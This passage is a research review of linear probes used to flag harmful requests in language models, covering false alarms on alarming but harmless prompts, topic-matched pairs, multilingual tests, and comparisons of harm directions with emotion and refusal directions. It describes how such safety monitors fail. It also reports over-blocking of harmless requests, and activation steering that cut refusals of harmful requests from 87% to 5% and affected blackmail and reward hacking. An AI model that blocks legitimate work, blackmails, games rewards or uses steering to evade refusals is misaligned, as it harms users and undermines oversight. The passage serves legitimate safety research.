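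The direction is also not unique. Llorente-Saguer fitted one direction to each activation coordinate's maximum across tokens, and another to the last token's activation. Both separated harmful from harmless prompts well, but they were about 73 degrees apart. Removing the second direction from the activations hardly affected detection by the first method. He concludes that a probe finds a direction that works for a particular way of extracting activations, and that this direction may not be the feature the model uses.

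### Biological terms and posts about self-harm

Specialists often use the same alarming words as people who want to cause harm, so their conversations are a useful test. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) studied probes that monitor conversations for attempts to make biological or chemical weapons. They chose about 64 biological terms, many of them names of dangerous agents and toxins, and had Claude write harmless prompts around them in 12 settings, such as crossword clues, translations and spelling corrections. A second version of Claude rated how suspicious each prompt was, and the team kept the 448 it rated as clearly innocent.

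All the probes ranked these prompts less accurately than the prompts in the main tests. A language model fine-tuned as a classifier also did worse, so the problem is not limited to probes. In one false alarm, a science-fiction writer had asked whether "Neo-Ebola" was too obviously based on a real virus. He et al. note that probes in earlier work made similar mistakes, although their training data included plenty of harmless biology.

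Removing the influence of single words might not be enough to prevent false alarms. Most of the probes also flagged requests for advice about Plague Inc., a game in which the player tries to infect the world. These conversations are about spreading disease throughout, and only the fictional setting makes them harmless.

*Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros, 2026) found a similar pattern with social media posts. Probes were trained to separate 200 posts about self-harm from 200 others, and the best probe for each of four models had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.82. Most false alarms were posts promoting mental health, posts that began with a content warning, or descriptions of somebody else's crisis. These posts share much of their vocabulary with posts by people who want to hurt themselves, but the writers do not express their own distress.

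This is closer to a test of emotional tone than the studies of chatbot requests, but it still does not isolate tone. The probes flagged both descriptions of a friend's crisis, which are likely to be bleak, and posts encouraging people to seek help, which may be hopeful. The posts' shared subject therefore explains the flags better than sadness does. Some of these flags may not be mistakes under a broader definition of harm, because a friend in crisis can be in real danger. The probes may still have learned something about tone from their training data. One published example of a harmless post praises an "incredible performance" in a game, which differs from a suicidal post in mood as well as danger.

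### Proposed repairs

He and colleagues tried to stop single words from dominating a probe's decision. Their probe scores each token and averages the scores over a window of the latest 16 tokens. An earlier probe of this kind gave most weight during training to the highest-scoring window. The new one uses the average of the eight highest-scoring windows and penalizes scores that vary sharply within harmless conversations.

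In the biology tests on Llama 3.1, these changes raised AUROC from 0.974 to 0.982. The benefit was greater at strict thresholds. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless conversations, the new probe caught about 36% more harmful conversations than the earlier one. On the innocent prompts with biological terms, AUROC rose modestly, by 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 and 2.7 points for Qwen3.

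It is less clear why the method works. He and colleagues attribute the gain to requiring evidence from several parts of the text, but neighbouring windows overlap, so one word can satisfy the new rule on its own. Suppose the word "anthrax" scores 32 and every other token scores 0. Up to 16 windows contain the word, and each averages 2. The eight highest windows then average 2, the same as the single highest one. Windows that do not overlap would test the explanation more directly.

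A second repair changes the model's input. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message, such as a request to begin the reply by classifying the input as malicious or benign. They took the activation at the end of this instruction. A chatbot can then discard the instruction before it replies to the user. David and Fomin tested three models on 13 collections and always left the test collection out of the training data.

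The instruction raised average AUROC by 3.8 points for Llama, 3.2 for Gemma and 0.6 for Qwen, which already scored highly without it. Asking the model to classify the message as "A" or "B", without explaining the letters, worked about as well. Asking it to classify the message by length also worked about as well for Gemma, but made the results for Llama slightly worse. The gain in AUROC therefore does not seem to depend on getting the model to consider whether the message is malicious.

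David and Fomin do not claim that the resulting probe detects real harmfulness. Their main measure compares malicious prompts with one fixed pool of harmless ones, so it does not show whether the instruction reduces false alarms on alarming but harmless requests.

Developers can also add many harmless requests that sound harmful to the training data, as Mishra and colleagues did in their larger training sets. They set each probe's threshold so that it flagged as many of the altered Alpaca instructions as the model refused. At this threshold, probes trained on 2,000 examples per class caught harmful prompts at a rate 47 to 57 percentage points higher than the model's refusal rate. A classifier that used sentence embeddings gained only about 3 points from the same training examples. The activations evidently contained information that helped the probes discount alarming words once the training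 data included enough harmless requests that sounded harmful.

The improvement did not extend to harmless prompts that contained jailbreak tactics. At the same threshold, the linear probe at the end of the request flagged 59% of these prompts, while the models refused about 4%. The extra training examples had reduced false positives caused by alarming words, but not those caused by elaborate role-play or strange instructions.

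## Pairs of requests that share a topic but differ in harm

XSTest's pairs share words but often differ in subject. "How do I kill a Python process?" is about computers and "How do I kill a person?" is about murder, so a detector could tell them apart by subject alone. A stricter test also keeps the subject the same. For example, two requests might both concern phishing, but only one would help someone steal. One asks for a text message that tricks bank customers into revealing their passwords, and the other asks for a checklist that helps bank staff recognise such messages.

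Matching requests on topic removes much of the signal from taboo and controversy, because both depend largely on the topic. If one request is about how to forge ballots in a disputed election and the other is about how officials detect forged ballots, both involve the dispute. Some difference in taboo remains, because asking for help with a crime breaks a social rule, while asking how to prevent it does not.

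The effect is easy to see if we add a topic to the earlier formula. Let t be the vector for a request's topic, so that the activation is

h = t + y·u + s·v,

where u again stands for harm and v for unpleasant tone. Subtracting the harmless partner's activation from the harmful request's leaves u + (s₁ − s₀)v, where s₁ and s₀ are the tones of the harmful and harmless request. The topic cancels out, but tone cancels only if both requests have the same tone. Suppose one landlord wants a furious note that will terrify his tenant into leaving, and the partner request is for a calm leaflet on tenants' rights. A probe that responds only to hostility would rank this pair correctly. It could not do so if the partner request were for an equally furious note about unpaid rent.

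### A threshold carried over to matched pairs

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Dominik Schwarz tested probes on 450 topic-matched pairs of requests, all of which he reviewed by hand. He labelled a request harmful if fulfilling it would materially help someone do harm. Dangerous vocabulary alone did not make a request harmful, nor did asking to translate, analyse or moderate dangerous material. The harmless partners therefore ask for work such as research, moderation or prevention on the same topic. The language model Qwen 2.5 32B drafted the 70 pairs in his main set, which covers ten categories. The other 380 pairs are split into three sets.

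Schwarz's rules required the two requests to share a concrete topic and a comparable form, but not an emotional tone. A second, automated judge agreed with 94% of his labels. It found the same topic in 93% of its assessments of the pairs, but a similar form in only 72%.

He computed a difference-in-means direction from AdvBench and Alpaca requests for each of five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. He chose the thresholds on separate requests from the same sources. The thresholds caught 94% to 98% of AdvBench requests that he had not used in either step. He then applied the same directions and thresholds to the matched pairs.

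AUROC fell from 0.996–0.999 on the original sources to 0.701–0.860 on the 70 main pairs. The probes still caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests, but they also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless partners. On the three further sets, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B and two Mistral models blocked at least 96% of the harmless partners, so they flagged nearly every request on a dangerous topic. The probes for two Qwen models blocked 47% to 77% of them.

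### Why good ranking within pairs is not enough

The same probes scored the harmful request higher than its partner in 83% to 93% of the main pairs, depending on the model. A filter cannot use this ranking directly, because a user sends one request without its partner, so the filter has to compare that request's score with a threshold shared by all topics.

Suppose a probe adds 8 points for explosives, 6 for phishing, 4 for burglary and 2 for fake concert tickets, plus 1 more if the request is harmful.

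| Topic | Harmful request | Harmless partner |
|---|---|---|
| Explosives | 9 | 8 |
| Phishing | 7 | 6 |
| Burglary | 5 | 4 |
| Fake tickets | 3 | 2 |

The harmful request scores higher than its harmless partner in all four pairs, so pair ranking is perfect. AUROC also compares requests across topics, and a harmless request about explosives outscores three of the four harmful requests. The harmful request scores higher in only 10 of the 16 comparisons between a harmful and a harmless request, giving an AUROC of 0.625. A threshold of 2.5 blocks every harmful request but also three of the four harmless ones, while a threshold of 8.5 blocks no harmless requests but only one harmful one. No threshold classifies more than five of the eight requests correctly. A developer who set the threshold at 1 because recipes score 0 would block all eight.

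Schwarz tested whether matching helped the ranking in this way. He kept the same scores but compared each harmful request with a randomly chosen harmless request from the same category instead of its own partner. The share ranked correctly fell by 5 to 13 percentage points, with the largest fall in Mistral 7B, from 89% to 76%. For the largest model, Qwen 2.5 32B, the fall from 93% to 88% could be chance. So even within a category, the details of a topic seem to affect the scores of both requests in a pair.

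A new threshold would correct only part of the problem. If the scores in each class followed bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would classify about 65% of each class correctly at an AUROC of 0.701, and about 78% at 0.860. Either accuracy would be a clear improvement for a probe that blocks nearly everything, but would still be too low for most filters.

### Results with other probes

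The high rate of false blocking depends on both the model and how the developer fits the probe. The table compares the difference in means with other detectors Schwarz tried on the main pairs. The last two rows cover only the three smaller models.

| Detector | Training data | AUROC | Harmful requests caught | Partners blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.701–0.860 | 94–100% | 69–99% |
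| Logistic regression | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.799–0.893 | 43–67% | 1–7% |
| Word-based text classifier | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.535 | 73% | 66% |
| Character-based text classifier | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.567 | 79% | 80% |
| Difference in means, adjusted for how activations vary | 3,008 reviewed requests in 43 categories | 0.945–0.974 | 94–97% | 16–26% |
| Logistic regression | Other matched pairs | 0.986–0.995 | not comparable | not comparable |

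Logistic regression trained on the same sources had the opposite problem from the difference in means. It blocked few of the harmless requests but missed between a third and a little over half of the harmful ones. A threshold set on ordinary data can therefore be too low or too high for matched pairs, depending on the probe.

The text-only classifiers lost more accuracy than the probes, falling from AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987 on the original sources to close to chance on the pairs. Any detector trained on AdvBench and Alpaca can rely on differences in topic, so the drop is not specific to activations. But because the probes lost less accuracy, they must also have used something beyond the words that distinguish those two collections.

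The adjusted difference in means provides the strongest evidence against a general limit on probes. It corrects for overlap between directions, much as logistic regression does, and Schwarz fitted it without labels from the matched pairs. With a threshold set on the reviewed requests, it caught nearly as many harmful requests as the plain difference in means and blocked far fewer partners. On the largest set, with 217 pairs, it caught 81% to 85% of the harmful requests and blocked 5% to 7% of the partners. More varied training data probably explain much of the gain, because logistic regression trained on AdvBench and Alpaca did worse. The result may somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Schwarz chose it for the test after seeing that it ranked the pairs well.

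The probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca also blocked few of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, and the logistic regression probes blocked none. This fits Llorente-Saguer's finding that a similar direction separated those prompts well from harmful requests. A question about killing a Python process contains an alarming word but has an innocuous subject, whereas the harmless requests in the main pairs are about phishing or weapons. So these probes may respond more to a dangerous topic than to a single alarming word. Length could also contribute, because each request in the main pairs has 20 to 38 words and XSTest's questions are short.

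### Training on matched labels

Schwarz trained logistic regression on the pairs themselves, keeping both members of each test pair out of the training data. The classifiers separated the two classes almost completely, with an AUROC of 0.986 to 0.995 on the main pairs. They also reached 0.939 to 0.982 on two of the other sets without further training. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the classes.

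That information may not be about harm, because the harmless partners ask for research, moderation and prevention, and a classifier could learn to recognise those tasks instead. In a test on the three smaller models, adding the activations to a text-based predictor did not improve its AUROC. Evidently, a classifier trained on matched labels could tell the harmful and harmless requests in pairs like these apart from the text alone.

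Classifiers in an earlier version of the paper, trained on a partly different collection of pairs, blocked 80% to 100% of XSTest's safe prompts when their threshold caught 95% of the harmful requests in the pairs. This may be because a safe prompt such as a request to kill a computer process doesn't look like research or moderation. When Schwarz tested the classifiers on a batch of pairs generated separately from the training batch, their AUROC fell from about 0.9 to between 0.66 and 0.78, and a text classifier's fell from about 0.85 to 0.6 or less. Some of the apparent success had come from quirks that pairs in the same batch shared.

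The models seem able to tell the requests apart. Qwen 2.5 32B was given 151 pairs in both orders, and 98% of the time it picked the request that would do more harm if fulfilled. A probe on the same model ranked only 87% of the pairs correctly. This suggests that the probe is mainly at fault, although the model had the easier task of comparing two requests side by side, while the probe judged each one alone.

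Schwarz then put a space between all neighbouring letters. The model's choices were as accurate as before, but the share of harmful requests above the probe's threshold fell from 95% to 58%. The probe read only the first 64 tokens, and the spaced requests were longer than that, so some of the drop may come from the missing text rather than the odd spacing.

Schwarz calls the pattern an "entanglement wall". He set numerical criteria for it before the test, and only three of the five differences in means met all of them. All five blocked far more than 20% of partners, the level he counted as an operating problem, so the other two must have missed a different criterion. Schwarz limits the claim to the models and methods he tested. More varied training data gave better results, so the pattern looks more like a weakness of probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca than a limit of the models.

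### Hard negatives in ten languages

A hard negative is a harmless text written to resemble a harmful one. An easy negative is a harmless text from an unrelated source, such as an Alpaca instruction. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) compared the two in English and nine other languages.

Balani and Panda were responding to a study by Aziz and others, who found that a harm direction from widely used languages worked almost as well in languages with little training data, even though refusals of harmful requests fell from 87.9% to 43.9%. Aziz and others concluded that the models still represented harm in those languages and mainly needed a different threshold. Balani and Panda object that the harmless requests in the test may have been too easy to tell apart from the harmful ones, which could have concealed a weaker representation.

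For each model (Qwen2.5-7B and Aya Expanse 8B), they trained one probe on English AdvBench and Alpaca prompts and another on XSTest. They then used a translation model to translate the prompts into the other languages and tested the probes on the translations. Unlike Schwarz, who only tested on hard negatives, they also trained the second probe on them. The table shows how much lower AUROC was on XSTest than on AdvBench and Alpaca, averaged over each group of languages.

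| Languages | Fall for Qwen | Fall for Aya |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| French, Spanish, Mandarin | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| Vietnamese, Arabic, Hindi | 0.042 | 0.019 |
| Swahili, Telugu, Amharic | 0.276 | 0.251 |

The contrast is clearest in Amharic, where a probe on Qwen had an AUROC of 0.977 on easy negatives but only 0.561 on hard ones, which is not reliably better than chance. So a probe that scores well on easy negatives may still fail to distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones that resemble them, even in the same language. The best layer for English was also later with hard negatives, at layer 23 instead of 13 in Qwen and layer 20 instead of 3 in Aya. The easy comparison, separating AdvBench from Alpaca, apparently requires less processing.

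XSTest contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe contrasts. Balani and Panda incorrectly describe their 200 harmful prompts as "safe requests deliberately written to resemble unsafe ones" and their 250 harmless prompts as the remaining safe ones. The mistake is probably in the description and not in the labels, because the class sizes match the original and an English AUROC of 0.997 would be hard to explain if both classes were safe and there were no difference in harm to detect.

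The English score may also be too high because the probes may have been trained on prompts similar to the ones they were tested on. Balani and Panda used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the prompts into five parts and tests each part with a probe trained on the other four. They mention no rule for keeping similar prompts together. If they split the prompts at random, a probe tested on a safe prompt would have been trained on about 19 of the other 24 safe prompts of its type. Tsatsos kept whole types out of training and got no more than 0.931 on XSTest, although he used mostly different models and a different way of reading activations.

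The overlap is more serious in the other languages, where the test prompts are translations of the English training prompts. The probe was trained on 450 prompts, each represented by at least 3,584 numbers, which is enough to fit every label. If the model represents a French sentence much like its English original, the probe can give it the original's label without having learned anything general about harm. The AUROC of 0.993 in French therefore doesn't show how the probe would handle new French requests. The low score in Amharic may mean only that the model handles Amharic poorly. The overlap also affects the easy negatives, but a rough measure of the subject is enough to separate the classes there.

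Translation errors could also explain part of the fall, but Balani and Panda conclude that translation quality cannot account for the difference between languages. They translated the XSTest prompts back into English and measured how closely the results matched the original spelling. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had nearly the same scores, yet AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese.

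But this check can miss the errors that matter most for XSTest, whose safe prompts often depend on an English word with two meanings. If the translation model rendered "kill a process" with a Telugu word for killing living things, translating it back would still produce "kill". The result would match the original even though a Telugu reader would find the sentence violent or meaningless. Native speakers would have to confirm that each safe prompt was still safe and each unsafe prompt still unsafe before the fall could count as evidence about the model.

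Another possible cause is that models split words in some languages into many more tokens. For each word of the English version, Qwen used about eight tokens in the Telugu prompts and one in the Mandarin ones. Hindi needed about five, but AUROC fell by only 0.069. When Balani and Panda included the token ratio in their analysis, neither it nor the amount of training data for a language had a statistically clear effect of its own, and nine languages are too few to separate these explanations.

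### Matched harmful and safe statements

In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) paired statements rather than requests, and paid particular attention to negation. In some pairs, one statement negates the other, as in "Black people are inferior" and "Black people are not inferior". Other pairs express opposing views in different words, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields".

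If only safe statements contained "not", a probe could score perfectly by detecting that word. The researchers prevented this in a set of 625 pairs by putting "not" sometimes in the safe statement and sometimes in the harmful one. The word appears in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones. A detector that labeled every statement with "not" harmful and the rest safe would be right only 52.6% of the time.

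They used contrast-consistent search, a method that trains a probe without harm labels. It adds "Yes" and then "No" to each statement and reads the model's activations for both versions. Let p⁺ be the probe's output for the "Yes" version and p⁻ its output for the "No" version, each between 0 and 1. Training minimises

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The left-hand term pushes the two outputs to add up to 1, and the right-hand term pushes one of them towards 0, which keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. The statement's score is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻.

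Sadiekh and colleagues also measured whether the scores of matched statements were consistent with each other. Their contradiction index multiplies the two "Yes" outputs in a pair, multiplies the two "No" outputs, and adds the products. A higher value means that the probe tends to accept both statements or reject both. If the "Yes" outputs are 0.92 for the safe statement and 0.14 for the harmful one, and the "No" outputs are 0.08 and 0.86, the index is about 0.20. If all four outputs are 0.5, the index is 0.5.

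A second measure, polar consistency, compares acceptance of one statement with rejection of its opposite. Its size is the gap between the two, and its sign is negative when the "Yes" and "No" versions favour different statements. Values near zero are best, but a probe that always output 0.5 would also score zero, so the measure is informative only alongside accuracy and the contradiction index.

The study covered 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. In the larger ones, 28% of the layers separated harmful from safe statements with at least 75% accuracy, compared with 1.6% in the smaller ones. Even in the more accurate layers of the larger models, the median contradiction index was 0.41, not far below the 0.5 that an uninformative probe would score.

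As a control, the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed the contradiction index by 0.32 on average, while switching from negated pairs to a set that also included reworded pairs changed it by only 0.07. Because negation was almost equally common in both classes, the probes must have been using how "not" changed the statement, rather than just whether the word was there.

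The statements control for alarming vocabulary better than for tone. "Inferior" appears in both statements about Black people, but one expresses contempt and the other rejects it. The second pair contrasts a disparaging claim about women with a compliment. A probe that responded to hostility towards the group could therefore distinguish the two statements in many of the pairs. Some of the harmful statements also don't meet a strict definition of harm, since a stereotype can be false and demeaning without putting anyone at risk in a given instance.

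Truth is also a confound, because the harmful statements are largely false claims about groups and their partners are largely true. The method was originally designed to find which statements a model represents as true, so high accuracy may mean only that the model represents the stereotypes as false. To check, a researcher could add harmless falsehoods, such as "Paris is in Spain", and true statements that endanger somebody, such as the address where a woman is hiding from a violent husband. If the probe scored the claim about Paris like a stereotype and the address like a safe statement, it would be detecting falsehood.

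## Harm directions compared with emotion directions

Two requests on the same topic can still differ in tone, so a probe that ranks them correctly may be responding to hostility rather than danger. Researchers can also separate the two by computing an unpleasantness direction in the same model and comparing it with the harm direction. If the model represents harm separately, some signal that distinguishes harmful from harmless texts should remain after accounting for tone.

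A brief search found no study that compares a harm direction with a valence direction in this way. The closest evidence comes from research on pain, emotions, and the difference between harmfulness and refusal.

### Angles, projection and steering

The simplest comparison is the angle between the two directions, which researchers usually report as its cosine. The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

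A harm direction might overlap a little with each of several emotion directions. *Coverage* measures the combined overlap as the share of a direction's squared length that lies in the space spanned by a set of emotion directions. For example, a direction with a cosine of 0.5 with each of two perpendicular emotion directions has a coverage of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) computes coverage for a sentiment direction, then repeats the calculation with random spaces that have the same number of dimensions, because a space with more dimensions covers more of any direction by chance.

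The angle between a harm direction and an emotion direction depends heavily on the texts used to compute them, even within the same model. Suppose again that harm adds a vector u of length 1 to the activation and unpleasantness adds a perpendicular vector v of length 2. If a researcher subtracts the average activation for neutral, harmless texts from the average for unpleasant, harmful ones, the harm direction is u + v, and its cosine with v is 0.89. If she subtracts the average for unpleasant, harmless texts instead, the harm direction is u, and its cosine with v is 0.

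A second method is to project out unpleasantness by subtracting each activation's component along the unpleasantness direction, then test the harm probe again. In the earlier example with the direction u + 0.8v, the widower's diary scored 3.2 and the burglar's question scored 1. With v removed, the diary scores 0 and the question still scores 1. If the model represented only tone, the projection would remove everything the probe could use, and AUROC would fall to 0.5.

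This test can mislead if many of the unpleasant texts used to compute the unpleasantness direction are threats. Projecting out that direction then removes part of the harm signal too, and the fall in AUROC makes the harm direction seem to depend on tone more than it does. Computing the unpleasantness direction only from harmless texts, such as sad and happy diary entries, is safer.

Steering tests whether a direction affects what the model does. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model processes a text, then looks for changes in its answers. The other two methods can show only that information is present, not that the model uses it. But steering can disturb a model in ways unrelated to the direction's meaning, so a random direction of the same length is an important control.

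### Directions for pleasant and unpleasant emotion

There is good evidence that language models represent emotional valence. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) describes work by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), who found directions for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. These were organised by valence and by arousal (how calm or excited an emotion is). Steering along them affected sycophancy, blackmail and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

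Two independent studies found a similar organisation in open models. Choi and Weber asked Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B to name the emotion in Reddit comments, then trained a probe to separate each pair of emotions. They treated each probe's accuracy as the distance between its two emotions and mapped the emotions from these distances. The map matched human ratings of valence and arousal better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. They trained the probes only on comments whose emotion the model had named correctly (about 19% for Gemma and 14% for Mistral), so the map may not describe how the models process comments whose emotion is harder to recognise.

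Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, used the same collection of comments to compute a direction for each of 27 emotions in Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models. They then fitted one axis for valence and another for arousal. In Llama, the positions of 44,728 words on the valence axis correlated with human ratings at 0.71. The correlation for arousal was only 0.23, perhaps because a single word says little about how excited a speaker is. Steering the model along the valence axis made its writing more positive or more negative.

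A valence axis like this one would not be ideal for testing a harm direction, because Reddit comments that express anger or disgust probably contain more insults, swearing and threats than comments that express joy. The axis may include taboo and even some harm, so projecting it out could remove these as well as tone.

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) used more suitable texts. They had Claude write first-person passages about four pleasant states, such as serenity and relief, and four unpleasant ones, such as weariness and frustration. They subtracted the average activation of the unpleasant passages from that of the pleasant ones, then removed the ten main components of variation among neutral passages. A passage about weariness is unpleasant but endangers nobody, so the resulting direction should be less mixed with harm. But it represents how a narrator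 feels, and may not capture the contempt in an insult or the hostility in a threat.

### Pain as a related case

Tagliabue and colleagues compared pain with other negative states in 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They computed separate directions for pain, fear, sadness, negative emotion and bad events in the world. Their main dataset has 20 sentences for each kind of painful situation and each kind of control.

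With naturally worded sentences, the method separated pain from the controls in every model (AUROC 0.91 to 1.00 on sentences it had not used). This alone is weak evidence that the models represent pain as such, because averages of word embeddings, which assign each word the same list of numbers in every context, reached 0.84 to 0.88 on the same task.

The angles varied greatly depending on which comparison sentences the researchers used. In the main analysis, they contrasted pain with all the controls together but each emotion with neutral sentences. They then repeated the analysis with a common baseline for all directions.

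| Directions | Cosine in the main analysis | All contrasted with neutral sentences | All contrasted with the pooled controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain and fear | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Pain and negative emotion | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Fear and negative emotion | 0.68 | 0.66 | not reported |

With neutral sentences as the baseline, pain was closer to negative emotion than fear was. The cosines in the main analysis were low largely because the pooled controls included fear and negative emotion, so subtracting the controls' average removed much of what pain shares with both. The example with u and v shows the same effect. Similarly, a harm direction computed from AdvBench and Alpaca could have a high cosine with unpleasantness even if the model represented the two separately.

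Even at a cosine of 0.77, about 40% of the pain direction's squared length lies outside the negative-emotion direction. Part of that remainder could come from quirks of the sentences. But the researchers also computed a pain direction from a second set of sentences, written to a rigid template, and its cosine with the first averaged 0.61. In the word embeddings, the cosine between the two pain directions was only 0.14 to 0.30. This suggests that the models represent something common to both sets of painful sentences that does not come from the individual words.

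Sadness was the hardest state to separate from pain, with a cosine of 0.38 in the main analysis. A similar study of harm should include several unpleasant states, because a harm direction could be nearly perpendicular to fear and still overlap with sadness or anger.

### Why pain is not harm

Pain and harm can each occur without the other. A vaccination hurts but protects the patient, and a pensioner who has just sent her bank details to a fraudster feels fine.

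The pain direction would also be a poor way to find people in danger, because it seems to respond to mistreatment of the model itself. Tagliabue and colleagues scored 420 short conversations in 21 categories. Conversations in which a user manipulated the model by telling it that its memories or perceptions were wrong (gaslighting) scored highest, at 0.85 standard deviations above the average. Conversations in which the user had a migraine, a kidney stone or a broken arm scored lowest, at 1.43 below the average, which was lower than even casual chat.

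The directions for fear and negative emotion did respond to users who were suffering. Conversations with grieving users scored 1.02 standard deviations above average on whichever negative direction responded most strongly. A probe that had learned one of these directions could therefore give a high harm score to the diary of the widower in the earlier example, whose grief endangers nobody.

### Injury without pain

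One control set from Tagliabue and colleagues comes closer to separating damage from unpleasantness. Its sentences describe injuries in which the injured person explicitly feels no pain. On the naturally worded pain direction, painful sentences scored about 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations above average, while these "numb" sentences scored between −0.4 and 0.3. In every model, the numb sentences scored below the painful ones but above all the other controls.

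This might mean that the models represent damage to a body even when it causes no unpleasant sensation, but a simpler explanation is that the sentences still contain words associated with pain, and the denial comes only near the end. When Tagliabue and colleagues averaged the activations over the whole sentence instead of using the last token, the numb sentences scored closer to the other controls. They suggest that the model may not yet have fully processed the denial at the last token.

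Sentences about numbness without injury, such as a dental patient who feels nothing after an anaesthetic, would be a useful further control. If they scored as high as the sentences about unfelt wounds, the word "pain" or its denial would explain the scores better than damage would. Even if they scored lower, the sentences about unfelt wounds would still carry some negative sentiment in the broader sense, because an unfelt wound is a bad situation. The refund message in the earlier fraud example is a stricter test because it describes nothing bad.

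### Harmfulness and refusal

The most detailed research on a harm direction distinguishes it from refusal, not from tone. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They took activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the model's reply. A few formatting tokens lie between the two and mark the end of the user's turn.

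Removing the formatting tokens reduced Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 59%. This suggests that the model detects harm while processing the request and selects a refusal only afterwards.

Harmful requests that the models answered and harmless requests that they refused supported this idea. At the end of the request, activations for these requests grouped with those for other requests by whether the request was harmful. Just before the reply, they grouped by whether the model would refuse.

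The researchers then computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction just before the reply. Adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The researchers therefore could not use refusals to tell whether the two directions had different effects.

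Zhao and colleagues added a question after each request, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual link between harm and refusal, since the model has to respond to a harmful request with an agreeable word. With harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed many answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". With harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed answers to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

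The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to all tokens because it had almost no effect when added to the request alone. This weakens the comparison, because differences in effect could reflect where each direction was added as well as what it represents. Still, the harmfulness direction clearly does more than make certain words more likely. It makes the model refuse in ordinary conversation but say "Certainly" when the question calls for that answer, as one would expect if it changes how the model judges the request.

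In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a similar separation between harmfulness and refusal in five model families. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions were closest around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular in the late layers. A comparison of harm and valence should also cover many layers, since two properties that overlap in one layer may separate in another.

Neither study controls for emotional tone. Chua and colleagues computed their harmfulness direction from AdvBench requests and ordinary conversations, which also differ in topic and vocabulary. Zhao and colleagues controlled somewhat better for vocabulary by including some of XSTest's safe prompts among their harmless examples. When a model refused a safe prompt, such as one about how to "strangle" financial options, it tended to represent that prompt as harmless at the end of the request. The direction may therefore be somewhat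 insensitive to alarming words, although Zhao and colleagues used similar prompts to compute it.

### Harm categories

A harm direction may also combine several narrower ones. Zhao and colleagues computed separate directions for categories of harmful request, such as physical harm, adult content and political campaigning. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.60 with those for the other categories. The corresponding refusal directions were more alike, averaging 0.89.

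They then tried to make the model judge requests about hate, harassment and violence harmless by subtracting one category's harmfulness direction at a time. The table shows how often the model answered "No" to the question about harm, at the most effective layer for each direction.

| Direction subtracted | Requests judged harmless |
|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 100% |
| Adult content | 100% |
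| Average of all categories | 52% |
| Political campaigning | 32% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model has a fine-grained understanding of different risks. The figures could also reflect differences in topic, because comparing a category's requests with unrelated harmless ones adds the category's subject matter to the direction. If u is a harm vector shared by all categories, t is the vector for a category's topic and t₀ is the average topic vector of the harmless requests, the direction is u + t − t₀. The directions would then differ between categories even if the model had a single representation of harm.

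Sexual content breaks taboos but need not hurt anyone, yet the direction computed from adult content was as effective as the one computed from hate and violence. Both directions may include offensiveness or taboo, while the political direction includes less of either. But the adult content requests may also involve real harm, such as exploitation, and some directions may work better only because they are longer. To separate these explanations, a researcher could compute a direction from consensual, harmless sexual content and neutral text, then subtract it from requests about violence. If this still changed the model's answers, taboo probably accounts for some of the adult content direction's effect.

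### Whether an unpleasantness direction would pass the same tests

Experiments by Sun and colleagues show that changes in refusal can have little to do with harm. Steering a model towards calmer emotions raised its refusal rate on XSTest from 8% to 86%, while steering it towards excitement lowered its refusal rate on the harmful requests in HarmBench from 87% to 5%. Random directions had no systematic effect. Steering did not change how dangerous the requests were, and there is no obvious reason why calm should make a request seem more harmful.

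Sun and colleagues suggest that steering acts partly on the words of the reply. Words that typically begin a refusal, such as "sorry", differ in valence and arousal from words that begin an answer, such as "sure", so steering can make a refusal more likely without changing any judgment about the request. They report clean control over refusal when steering arousal, so this result is not evidence that unpleasantness in particular drives refusals.

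The inverted question is a harder test. An unpleasantness direction that only favoured unpleasant words would probably make "No" more likely than "Certainly", and so would fail. But it could pass if it made the request itself seem bad. A request that seemed bad, like one that seemed dangerous, would prompt a refusal in ordinary conversation and a "Certainly" in answer to the question about harm.

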